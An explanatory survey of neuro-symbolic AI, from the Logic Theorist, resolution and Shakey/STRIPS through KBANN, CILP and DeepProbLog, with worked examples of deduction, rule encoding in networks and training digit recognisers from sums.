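# AI systems that join learned perception to theorem proving and symbolic reasoning

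## Perception, deduction and the ways of joining them

A neuro-symbolic system is a computer program that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. The network usually processes raw input, such as images or ordinary text, for which nobody can write adequate rules. The symbolic part draws conclusions from statements in a formal language, using rules that a person can read.

Much of the case for combining learned perception with symbolic reasoning comes from the faults of each alone. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) reviews five years of research on forecasting equipment failures. Learned models generally gave more accurate forecasts, but they needed large labelled datasets, transferred poorly to new environments and did not show how they reached a forecast. Hand-written rules were easy to inspect, but they raised many false alarms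 and needed experts to keep tuning them. A combined system might keep the strengths of both approaches, but it might also keep their weaknesses.

### Scores, rules and a conclusion

A delivery vehicle might send its camera images to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples. For each object in view, the network gives a score to every label on a fixed list. One object might score 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.07 for "cyclist" and 0.03 for "traffic cone", and a separate output might give 0.80 for "on the crossing". Engineers often treat these scores as probabilities, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 90% of the objects scored 0.90 for "pedestrian" are pedestrians.

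Now add two rules:

1. A pedestrian on a crossing has priority.
2. If anything ahead has priority, the vehicle must stop.

Suppose the program accepts the leading labels as facts. The object is a pedestrian and it is on the crossing, so by rule 1 it has priority, and by rule 2 the vehicle must stop. This is a deduction, a series of statements that are each either a premise or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. The network didn't need to be trained on pictures of vehicles stopping, and a change in traffic law would require a new rule but no new pictures. However, the deduction doesn't check the labels against the image, so if the object is really a traffic cone, every step is still correct and the vehicle stops anyway.

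Accepting the highest-scoring label also discards the network's uncertainty. A program can instead carry the scores through the rules. If errors in the two labels are independent, both premises hold with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the conclusion is assigned the same probability. Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but is often a poor assumption, since glare that blurs a pedestrian's outline also blurs the road markings.

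Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, built a toy task of this kind to compare programming tools. Each image holds a few coloured shapes, and the question is always whether a red shape sits above a blue circle. A network scores the colour and shape of each object and the spatial relation of each ordered pair of objects. A single rule combines those scores into a yes or no. During training on 1,000 images, the system receives only the correct answer for each image, not the colours of the objects.

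To the logical part of that system, "red" is a string of three letters. The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the input is the symbol's grounding, and here the network has to supply it. Yoshua Bengio (2019), in *Deep Learning for AI*, counted the lack of it among the faults of classical rule-based AI, whose symbols had no roots in low-level perception. Putting a network underneath gives the symbols some connection to the input, but not necessarily the intended one, because a yes or no about the whole picture constrains the meaning of "red" only loosely. (Logicians also speak of "grounding" a rule when they replace its variables with particular objects. That is a different operation, and "instantiation" is a safer word for it.)

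### Logics, provers, solvers and proof assistants

Propositional logic treats whole statements as units. Each is true or false, and the words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine them. To state the traffic rule for ten objects in propositional logic, a programmer needs ten separate rules. First-order logic looks inside the statements. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and variables with the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists", so one line covers every object:

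∀x (Pedestrian(x) ∧ OnCrossing(x) → HasPriority(x))

The formula reads: for every x, if x is a pedestrian and x is on the crossing, then x has priority. Where the objects are few and known, a program can expand such a formula into propositional form. For a picture with five objects, the question about red shapes and blue circles becomes 20 cases, one for each ordered pair. In general, no such expansion is available. Because first-order logic is more expressive, a program cannot always settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, as it can for propositional logic given enough time. A suitable program will eventually find a first-order proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Five of the six tools that Sinha and colleagues tabulate use first-order logic in some form, and the sixth uses only propositional logic.

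A set of inference rules is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Soundness is the main benefit of the symbolic component, but it guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true. It does not make the premises, including any labels supplied by the network, more certain.

Three kinds of program reason with logic. One is the automated theorem prover, which searches by itself for a derivation of a statement from given axioms. A common method is refutation. In the delivery vehicle example, the prover would take the two rules and the two facts, add the claim that the vehicle does not need to stop, and combine statements until it reaches a contradiction.

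A solver instead checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. SAT (satisfiability) solvers handle variables that are either true or false. Twenty such variables allow about a million combinations, and each further variable doubles the number, so a modern solver does not try them in turn. It sets one variable, works out what that forces on the others and, when the forced values clash, records the reason so that the search avoids that clash from then on. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers add numbers and other data types. Given that a vehicle travels at 12 metres per second, brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared and must stop within 10 metres, an SMT solver will report that the constraints conflict, since stopping takes at least 12 metres. On suitable problems, solvers can also prove a conclusion by showing that the premises and the denial of the conclusion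 cannot all be true together.

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof that a mathematician or a program has written in the assistant's own language, such as Lean. Assistants come with large libraries and with tools that fill in routine steps. Any bugs in this code do little harm, because a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof against the basic rules of the logic. Trust in the proof therefore depends on the kernel and any axioms the user has added, not on the proof's source, so a neural network with no guarantees of its own can safely supply candidate proofs.

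### Four joins and a disputed list

In a talk at the 2020 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the ways of combining learning with symbolic reasoning into six types. Later surveys often refer to his list. Its notation is awkward, but the list is built from four basic arrangements.

One way to join perception and logic is for a network to turn the input into symbols that a reasoner then computes with, as in the delivery vehicle. This is Kautz's Type 3, which *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) calls "cooperative". *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) counts the neuro-symbolic concept learner, which answers questions about pictures, as Type 3, along with DeepProbLog, a logic programming language in which networks supply the probabilities of some facts.

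The main program can also be symbolic and call a neural network whenever it needs an estimate. Kautz's example of this Type 2, or "nested", design is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches through possible moves and uses networks to judge which ones are worth exploring. AlphaGeometry takes a similar approach to geometry proofs, using a language model to suggest constructions to a symbolic prover.

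The call can also go the other way, from a network to a symbolic reasoner. Logic-LM, one of the systems that Sinha and colleagues describe, uses a large language model (a network trained to predict text) to translate a question into formal notation, and a symbolic reasoner then works out the answer. Kautz's Type 6 comes closest to this arrangement, but it requires symbolic reasoning inside the neural engine, whereas Logic-LM's reasoner is a separate program.

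Finally, logical rules can be applied only during training. Suppose a rule holds that every pedestrian is a person, and the network gives 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "person" for the same object. If the two scores are independent probabilities, the chance that the object breaks the rule is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. Adding a multiple of that number to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, pushes the scores towards satisfying the rule. Logic Tensor Networks, which fall under Kautz's Type 5, turn rules into part of the loss in this general way, and his Type 4 covers other ways of compiling rules into a network through training. The rules are not enforced after training, so the network can still break them on a new image. The tool CCN+ prevents this by building the requirements into the network's output layer.

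The boundaries between the types are not firm. Type 1 is ordinary deep learning with symbols such as words as input and output, and *Neurosymbolic AI* acknowledges that some may find its inclusion a stretch. Types 4 and 5 were a single type until Kautz split them after the talk. Sinha and colleagues describe the search in AlphaGo, the stock example, as a symbolic component inside a neural network, the reverse of Kautz's reading. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports several rival classifications and no single accepted one. It also presents Kautz's order as a scale of increasing maturity, with Type 6 as an ideal that, by Kautz's account, no existing system had reached. That scale is a poor guide to reliability, because a Type 3 system applies its rules to every answer, while a Type 5 system may have used its rules only in training.

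### System 1 and System 2

Many descriptions of these designs use the terms System 1 and System 2, which come from psychology. System 1 is fast, automatic judgment, such as recognising a familiar voice, and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning, such as multiplying 13 by 17. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the terms, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* later popularised them.

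Two groups did much to bring the labels System 1 and System 2 into AI, for different purposes. In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a 2019 address to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Bengio argued that neural networks had so far mastered mostly intuitive, perceptual tasks and should now expand to reasoning and planning. A slide from the same month, in Bengio (2019), *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, labels System 1 "Current DL" (deep learning) and System 2 "Future DL". This picture includes no separate logic engine. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, described how attention, the operation by which a network selects which items to process, lets one computation apply to whichever object fits, much as a rule of first-order logic applies to whatever x stands for.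 They listed what was still missing: discrete types, hard choices between candidates, and stronger machinery for deciding which pieces of knowledge to combine.

Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, preferred to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning. They matched machine learning to System 1 and symbolic logic to System 2, but called the match "a very loose parallel" and the two systems metaphors. They also wrote that human System 1, unlike the machine learning of the day, has some common sense and some grasp of cause and effect.

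Later writers have mostly dropped the caution. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, treats learning as a good fit for System 1 and symbolic planning as a good fit for System 2, and Sinha and colleagues do much the same. *Neurosymbolic Systems of Perception and Cognition* (2022) explains that this is a mistake because it confuses how a system represents knowledge (symbolically or not) with how it processes that knowledge (automatically or under deliberate control). The two often vary independently. Someone learning to ride a bicycle starts with deliberate control and ends with automatic skill, but hardly any of the knowledge is symbolic at either stage. Psychologists also have doubts about whether the traits assigned to each system belong together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites work by Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul showing that speed, effort and consciousness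 can be separated in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate.

Software also shows that speed does not reliably distinguish symbolic systems from neural ones. On the question about red shapes and blue circles, the tools that Sinha and colleagues compared took between 3.4 and 364 milliseconds per test image. Those times cover whole pipelines, not just the logic, but a hundredfold spread on one simple question makes "symbolic" a bad synonym for "slow". Conversely, a language model is a neural network, yet it works slowly and in sequence when it writes out pages of intermediate steps.

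In the master's thesis *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to argue that neural networks fundamentally fit the description of System 1, that symbolic systems fit System 2, and that intelligent behaviour needs both. A trade-off between computational resources and accuracy is a better basis for the pairing than introspection. However, the thesis's motivating example, an imagined assistant that adds small numbers correctly but gets larger ones wrong, has aged. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, report that in July 2026 somebody announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, found with the AI model Fable. They do not take such successes as a sign of System 2. In their view, a language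 model's step-by-step text is more of the same generation, and nothing in it checks the result. They are also promoting a memory architecture of their own. The System 1 and System 2 labels do not settle whether they are right, and it is more useful to ask which part of a design computes the answer and what checks it than which system the design resembles.

### Capability, reliability and self-interpretation

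Sinha and colleagues give greater reliability and lower data needs as reasons to join a network to a reasoner. Sound deduction alone cannot provide either. The network can still mislabel its input, the rules can leave out a case, and the symbols can be wrongly grounded. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the joined system is more capable or more reliable than a network or a reasoner alone, using a good network without the logic as the baseline.

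The logical part can explain a decision without interpreting the network beneath it. The delivery vehicle's reasoner can show that the order to stop followed from the labels "pedestrian" and "on the crossing", but this does not explain why the network scored those pixels 0.90.

Metacognition, in which a system monitors and reasons about its own processes, offers a partial answer. Booch and colleagues wanted a machine to detect when its fast part was inadequate and switch to the slow one, for instance when the fast part finds no solution, when a mistake would be dangerous or when somebody will need an explanation. A program can do this without looking inside the network, by monitoring its scores and its record of mistakes. Interpretation also requires true statements about the network's lower-level mechanisms, its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given image),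 in a form from which the reasoner can draw conclusions.

Human psychology is an unpromising model here, because someone learning to ride a bicycle can report the goal of staying upright but almost nothing about how they balance. A computer program has an advantage, because its other parts can read the network's weights and activations, which are stored as numbers. But those numbers are unlabeled, so a person or program has to establish which patterns of activation words like "pedestrian" and "crossing" stand for before a reasoner can deduce anything about the numbers in those terms. This is the grounding problem again, for symbols that refer to the network's internal activations.

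## Agents that reasoned by proof, 1956 to 2015

The first programs to reason by formal logic took no perceptual input. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived one of them, the Logic Theorist, in December 1955. The memoir *Allen Newell*, published by the National Academies Press, describes it as the landmark usually regarded as the birth of artificial intelligence. The program searched for proofs in propositional logic of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

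*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes a test of the Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. The program received the theorems in order and could reuse any it had already proved. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. The time needed rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step in the proof. With all its earlier results available, the program proved one theorem in a single step, in about ten seconds. With only the axioms and one of those results, the proof took three steps and fifteen minutes, and with the axioms alone the program failed to find a proof.

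If ten moves are possible at every step, there are a thousand sequences of three moves and ten billion sequences of ten. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to pick promising moves. Newell and colleagues estimated that the main exhaustive method they compared it with would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes. Rules of thumb reduce the number of moves to try, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with their length if more than one move remains at each step.

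### Resolution, and how to shut a window

First-order logic makes the search harder, because a variable can stand for any of infinitely many terms. Around 1960, programs replaced the variables with a batch of concrete terms, looked for a contradiction among the results, and tried again with a larger batch. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) replaced this cycle with a single rule of inference.

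Resolution works on clauses, which are statements joined by "or". It takes two clauses, one containing a claim and the other its denial, cancels that pair and joins what is left. From "P or Q" and "not P or R" it derives "Q or R". If the two claims match only after some substitution for their variables, the rule makes the most general substitution that works, an operation called unification. When nothing is left after cancelling, the clauses contradict each other. In one of Robinson's examples, a single resolution step refutes two clauses for which a standard older procedure would need to generate about 10²⁵⁶ instances.

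Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, gives a refutation short enough to follow in full. A robot is at place A, a window W is open at place B, and the task is to show that a state exists in which the window is closed. Every fact that can change includes the name of the state in which it holds. The initial state is S₀, go(x, y, s) is the state after the robot goes from x to y in state s, and shut(v, s) is the state after it shuts v in state s. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

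1. At(A, S₀). The robot starts at A.
2. Open(W, S₀). The window starts open.
3. Place(W, B). The window is at B, in every state.
4. ¬At(x, s) ∨ At(y, go(x, y, s)). A robot that goes to y is then at y.
5. ¬At(u, s) ∨ ¬Place(v, u) ∨ ¬Open(v, s) ∨ Closed(v, shut(v, s)). Shutting an open window at the robot's own location closes it.
6. ¬Open(x, s) ∨ Open(x, go(y, z, s)). An open window stays open when the robot moves.
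7. ¬Closed(W, s). This denies the goal: the window is closed in no state.
8. ¬At(u, s) ∨ ¬Place(W, u) ∨ ¬Open(W, s), from 5 and 7.
9. ¬At(B, s) ∨ ¬Open(W, s), from 3 and 8.
10. ¬At(x, s) ∨ ¬Open(W, go(x, B, s)), from 4 and 9.
11. ¬Open(W, go(A, B, S₀)), from 1 and 10.
12. ¬Open(W, S₀), from 6 and 11.
13. A contradiction, from 2 and 12.

The proof also supplies a plan. A record of what replaced s in line 7 gives shut(W, go(A, B, S₀)), which means going from A to B and then shutting the window. Cordell Green built this method into a program, so a general theorem prover could plan a robot's actions.

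Without line 6, the proof stops at line 11, even though line 6 seems too obvious to write down. The prover could derive that the window was open before the robot moved, but nothing about the window afterwards. The problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem. A robot with 10 actions and 20 changeable properties could need close to 200 statements like line 6, and the prover would have to apply them after every action in a plan, for every fact that still mattered.

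### Shakey and STRIPS

Green's colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute were building a robot on which to try such methods. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes a cart the size of a small refrigerator, with touch-sensitive feelers, a range-finder and a television camera. The team called the robot Shakey because the camera shook so much when the cart moved. It rolled between rooms and pushed large boxes. The first complete version, finished in 1969, planned by proof, much as in the window example.

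Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, identified two faults in that approach. It faced the frame problem, and it used a single proof search to answer two separate questions: which actions to try, and what follows from the facts in a given state. They called the result "gross inefficiency". Their planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), used the theorem prover only for the second question.

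In STRIPS, each action has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For "go from x to y", the precondition is that the robot is at x. The planner deletes that fact and adds that the robot is at y. By convention, all other facts stay the same, so line 6 is unnecessary. The theorem prover checks whether the goal follows from the current facts. If it finds no proof, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof to identify what is missing and looks for an action that would add it. The precondition of that action then becomes a new goal.

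Nilsson and Fikes worked through a case with the robot at a, box B at b and box C at c. The goal was to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The robot must be at c to move C, so STRIPS plans for it to go there and push C to a place not yet specified. The robot must then be at b to move B, so STRIPS chooses b as the place to push C, which also brings the robot to b. Pushing B to k completes the three-action plan.

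The convention about unchanged facts caused difficulties. If the planner infers that two boxes are next to each other, it must drop that conclusion when one of them moves, even though the action's list mentions only the box's position. The designers had to tag every such derived fact with the basic facts on which it depended. STRIPS also assumed that only the robot's actions changed the world. Fikes and Nilsson later called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and it took others many years to give it a precise meaning. The solution was still the basis of most research on automatic planning for a long time, which suggests that a usable approximation mattered more to researchers than a logically clean answer.

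### Facts from a camera

The camera could supply few of the facts that Shakey's planner needed. Programs for analysing its pictures located objects and helped the robot establish its own position, but the people who chose the predicates and wrote the axioms had already decided what kinds of things the robot could recognise. The first version could identify an object's type with a few tests. Raphael explains that if the scene could contain only a rectangular or a triangular object, a program needed only to look for pairs of parallel lines.

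Shakey the robot worked in a room built to suit its camera. The project reports collected in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describe boxes and wedges in plain red, grey or white, floor tiles with no detectable markings, and lighting that almost eliminated shadows. Black paint would have given more contrast, but the range-finder needed reflected light, so the team switched to red, which still looked dark to the camera. They had decided at the outset not to do extensive research on vision because they expected existing methods to be good enough. They later wrote that their first step towards a general capability was "very small indeed".

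Errors in perception and movement could make a correct plan fail. The 1969 version carried out its plans without checking progress, and Raphael reports that long, complicated plans had almost no chance of success. For the second version, the team added an execution monitor. After each action, it checked whether the facts that the rest of the plan relied on were still true, and it could repeat a step, skip an unnecessary one or call for a new plan. The monitor was an early, limited form of metacognition. By Fikes and Nilsson's own account, it treated the sensor readings as correct. If a reading contradicted the plan, the monitor made no allowance for sensor error and could not take a second reading.

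Programs without cameras had a similar problem, because people had to write their facts and rules by hand. This is known as the "knowledge engineering bottleneck" (Barua 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic AI*). The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied large collections of such rules in medicine and industry. They were useful in narrow fields, but experts also had to correct the rules by hand.

### Rules as starting weights

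In 1990, Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier described a way to repair rules by training a neural network on examples. Their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network), turns a set of propositional rules into a network that initially gives much the same answers as the rules.

To encode the rule that a pedestrian on a crossing has priority, KBANN creates a unit for the conclusion and connects it to a unit for each of the two conditions, being a pedestrian and being on a crossing. Each connection has a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires the condition to be false. The conclusion's unit has a threshold of (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true, so here the threshold is 6. If both conditions are true, the unit's net input is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which the standard S-shaped function turns into an output of 0.88. If only one is true, the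 net input is −2 and the output is 0.12. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and a further unit with a threshold of 2 activates when any of them does.

The conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another, so chains of rules become successive layers. KBANN then adds connections with weights close to zero, including some from inputs that no rule mentions, so that training can use evidence the experts overlooked. Finally, it trains the whole network on examples by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error.

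The best-known test of KBANN concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA that mark where a cell starts to copy a gene. The dataset had 106 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, each 57 letters long, and 53 of them were promoters. The rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that, applied literally, they recognised none of the promoters. The researchers trained on 105 sequences, tested on the remaining one and repeated this for every sequence. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network without the rules made 8, and ID3, a method that learns decision trees, made 19. The rules therefore seem to have been a good starting point for learning, even though they were useless as a classifier. But KBANN made only four fewer errors than the ordinary network on one small dataset, which is weak evidence for a general advantage.

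CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), which Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published in 1999, does the same for logic programs. A logic program is a list of clauses of the form "to prove B, prove A₁, A₂ and so on". CILP translates it in four steps:

1. It makes one hidden unit for each clause, an input unit for each statement that appears as a condition and an output unit for each conclusion.
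2. It gives every connection a weight of W, or −W for a negated condition.
3. It sets the thresholds so that a hidden unit switches on only if all its conditions hold, and an output unit switches on if at least one of its clauses does.
4. It feeds each output back to the input unit for the same statement.

Unlike KBANN's thresholds, CILP's guarantee that true and false values stay separate along a chain of rules. In KBANN, the 0.88 from one rule becomes 0.82 after a second rule with a single condition, so true and false values get closer with each rule. CILP's units range from −1 to 1, and the designer picks a cut-off. If it is 0.5, values above 0.5 count as true and values below −0.5 count as false. Two true conditions then contribute at least 0.5W + 0.5W = W, while one true and one false contribute at most W − 0.5W = 0.5W. A threshold of 0.75W separates the cases, and if W is large enough,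 the output is again above 0.5 or below −0.5.

The feedback lets a network with one hidden layer carry out a deduction of any length. With the delivery vehicle's two rules, the first pass makes "has priority" true, the second makes "must stop" true, and the third changes nothing. For a suitable class of programs, the values always settle like this and match what the program logically implies. After training on examples, the network may no longer match the original program.

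### Getting the rules back out

Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, describe the method as a cycle of translating rules into a network, training it, running it, and extracting rules from it again. Extraction is the step that bears on whether logic can describe a network's lower-level mechanisms, and it again required an exponential search. A promoter sequence has 57 positions with four possible letters each, which gives about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs, too many to list the network's response to each.

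Towell and Shavlik's 1993 method used the network's weights instead. For each unit, it grouped incoming connections of similar weight and replaced each weight with its group's average. It dropped groups too weak to affect the result, retrained the thresholds, and wrote out the rest as rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". They reported that these rules were about as accurate on the promoter data as the network itself. The form of the rules also suggests why the original rules had failed, since real promoters tend to match most of the expected pattern but rarely all of it.

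This was a modest case of turning weights into logic, and it depended on favourable conditions. The inputs were letters of DNA, which already had agreed meanings, and the hidden units had names because people had built them from named rules. The method assumed that training had not changed the units' meanings much. Mark Craven and Shavlik's Trepan (1996) avoided that assumption by querying a trained network and fitting a decision tree to its outputs, but such a tree describes the network's behaviour and not the mechanism behind it. Attempts after 2017 to extract programs from networks had to deal with units that nobody had named.

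KBANN and CILP were also limited to propositional rules, with a fixed unit for every statement. First-order rules apply to any number of objects, and researchers had trouble representing them in a network of fixed size. Researchers had proved that symbolic and neural systems are equivalent in principle, but Besold and colleagues point out that one of these proofs gives no method for constructing the symbolic counterpart of a given network. They also write that combining background rules with learning from data had worked better than either alone, particularly on noisy data. Several of them, including d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha, had built such systems.

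### Networks that could see

In 2012 a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image recognition contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network worked on ordinary photographs, with the shadows, clutter and patterned surfaces that Shakey's designers had used paint and lighting to eliminate.

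Researchers disagreed about what this meant for logic. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected major progress from systems that combined learned representations with complex reasoning, but they wanted operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. Neural-symbolic researchers hoped instead that deep networks would supply abstract concepts for logic to operate on. In 2017, Besold and colleagues still described this as a hope and listed the move from tidy symbols to vectors of sensor readings as an unsolved problem.

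Neither view included a way to get the particular facts a reasoner needs. The ImageNet network had learned its thousand categories from about 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. Nobody had labelled photographs on that scale to record whether a box blocks a doorway or a window is open.

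## Training perception through logical rules, 2016 to 2021

Labelling every fact in a photograph takes a lot of work, but a label for something that follows from those facts may already exist. For example, a bank's records hold the total of a handwritten deposit slip, even though nobody has labelled its digits. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers built several systems that use such indirect labels to train a neural network to interpret images. Logical rules connect the network's outputs to the label, and the training error passes back through the rules to the network.

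Backpropagation cannot carry that error through ordinary deduction, because it relies on how much a small change in each output would change the error. In the delivery vehicle, raising the score for "pedestrian" from 0.90 to 0.91 does not change the error, because the vehicle stops in both cases. These systems therefore replace all-or-nothing deduction with a calculation that responds to small changes.

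### Learning digits from their sums

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, started from ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities, and let neural networks supply some of those probabilities. Their standard demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training example is a pair of images with only the sum of the two digits as its label. The program has two lines. One declares a neural predicate, a logical statement whose probability comes from a neural network. Given an image, the network assigns a probability to each of the ten statements from "it shows 0" to "it shows 9". The other line is the rule of addition, here with simpler names:

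`sum(A, B, S) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), S is M + N.`

In words, images A and B add up to S if A shows M, B shows N and S is M + N.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the only digits are 0, 1 and 2. The network gives the first image the probabilities p₁ = (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the second p₂ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the label is 2. Three pairs of digits have that sum:

P(sum = 2) = p₁(0)p₂(2) + p₁(1)p₂(1) + p₁(2)p₂(0) = 0.03 + 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.42

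Training maximizes the logarithm of this probability, here ln 0.42 ≈ −0.87. Each output appears in one of the three products, multiplied by the probability of the digit that would complete the sum. The derivative of ln P with respect to an output is therefore that digit's probability divided by 0.42. For p₁(1), it is 0.5 / 0.42 ≈ 1.19.

All six derivatives are positive, but the three probabilities for an image cannot all rise because they must add up to one. The network's last step, called softmax, keeps their total at one when it converts three raw scores into probabilities. Working back through softmax gives a gradient at each raw score equal to the digit's probability once the sum is known, minus its current probability. The pair 1 + 1 contributes 0.35 of the 0.42, or 83%, so the gradient for "1" in the first image is 0.83 − 0.70 = 0.13.

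| Output | Probability | Partner's probability | Gradient of ln P at the output | Gradient of ln P at the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image, "0" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| First image, "1" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.19 | +0.13 |
| First image, "2" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Second image, "0" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Second image, "1" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.67 | +0.33 |
| Second image, "2" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | −0.23 |

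Ordinary backpropagation carries the gradient from the raw scores to the network's weights. This works without giving the logical part access to those weights or the network access to the rule.

In this example the label raises the probability of the network's original guess, but a label can also change which digit is most likely. If the sum were 3, only 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 would fit, with probabilities 0.21 and 0.10. The second image would then be a 2 with probability 0.21 / 0.31 = 0.68, although the network's original guess was 1.

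Some sums are more useful labels than others at the start of training, when the network gives all ten digits roughly equal probability. A sum of 9 then provides almost no gradient, because every digit appears in exactly one of ten equally likely pairs. A sum of 0 or 18 fits only one pair, so it identifies both digits. Once the network recognises some zeros and nines, other sums become informative too.

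In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) compared the program with a convolutional network, a standard design for images, which chose directly among the 19 possible sums of two digits. They also tested both approaches on pairs of two-digit numbers.

| Task | Training examples | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit sums | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
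| One-digit sums | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit sums | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

An accuracy of 97.2% on sums implies about 98.6% on single digits, if errors are independent and rarely cancel out. Only the rule had to change for two-digit sums, so the digit network from the one-digit task needed no further training and scored 93.4%. DeepProbLog's advantage over the convolutional network is unsurprising, since DeepProbLog was given the rules of addition and the convolutional network had to learn them from examples. The result at 300 examples had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs.

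The same method can learn a missing step in a program that handles no images. In one test, the program specified bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours, but left a network to learn when to swap them. Manhaeve and colleagues trained it on lists of up to six numbers, and it then sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, also sorted lists of 64 without error after training on lists of two or three, but its accuracy fell to 21% after training on lists of four.

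Indirect labels do not always determine what the symbols mean. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the numerical label with a third image showing the sum, the network quickly learned to read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. They prevented this by penalizing the network for giving the same answer throughout a batch. In another task, each picture showed two coins and the label was only "same" or "different". Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 learned the intended meanings and 33 learned others that fit the labels equally well, such as heads and tails swapped. When ten pictures also had a label for one coin, 92 runs learned the intended meanings. The 33 runs are early examples of what researchers later called reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules with the wrong meanings.

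### Compiling rules, and the cost of exact probabilities

In digit addition, the probability of a sum is easy to calculate because the possible digit pairs exclude each other, so their probabilities add. ProbLog's usual example is harder because two events can occur together. A burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if she hears it (0.5). Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the case with both causes twice.

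ProbLog therefore rewrites the rules before calculating anything. It first collects the instances of the rules that matter to the question, and turns them into a propositional formula: Mary hears the alarm, and there is a burglary or an earthquake. It then compiles the formula into an equivalent one in which the alternatives joined by "or" exclude each other and the parts joined by "and" share no facts: Mary hears the alarm, and there is either an earthquake, or no earthquake but a burglary. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives an arithmetic circuit:

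0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14

The same circuit gives the derivatives, 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.40 for the burglary. In DeepProbLog, a neural network provides some of the circuit's inputs. The circuit stays the same when the network changes, so a program can compile it once and reuse it. One-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

Compilation is the slowest step, because the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Better compilation methods are unlikely to avoid this in general. Suppose a formula has n facts, each with probability ½. All 2ⁿ combinations are then equally likely, so multiplying the formula's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of combinations that make it true. Any program that calculates exact probabilities can therefore also count all of a formula's solutions, whereas a SAT solver needs to find only one. Counting solutions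 is among the hardest problems in a class called #P ("sharp P"), and nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every formula. Exact inference is at least as hard, so it is #P-hard.

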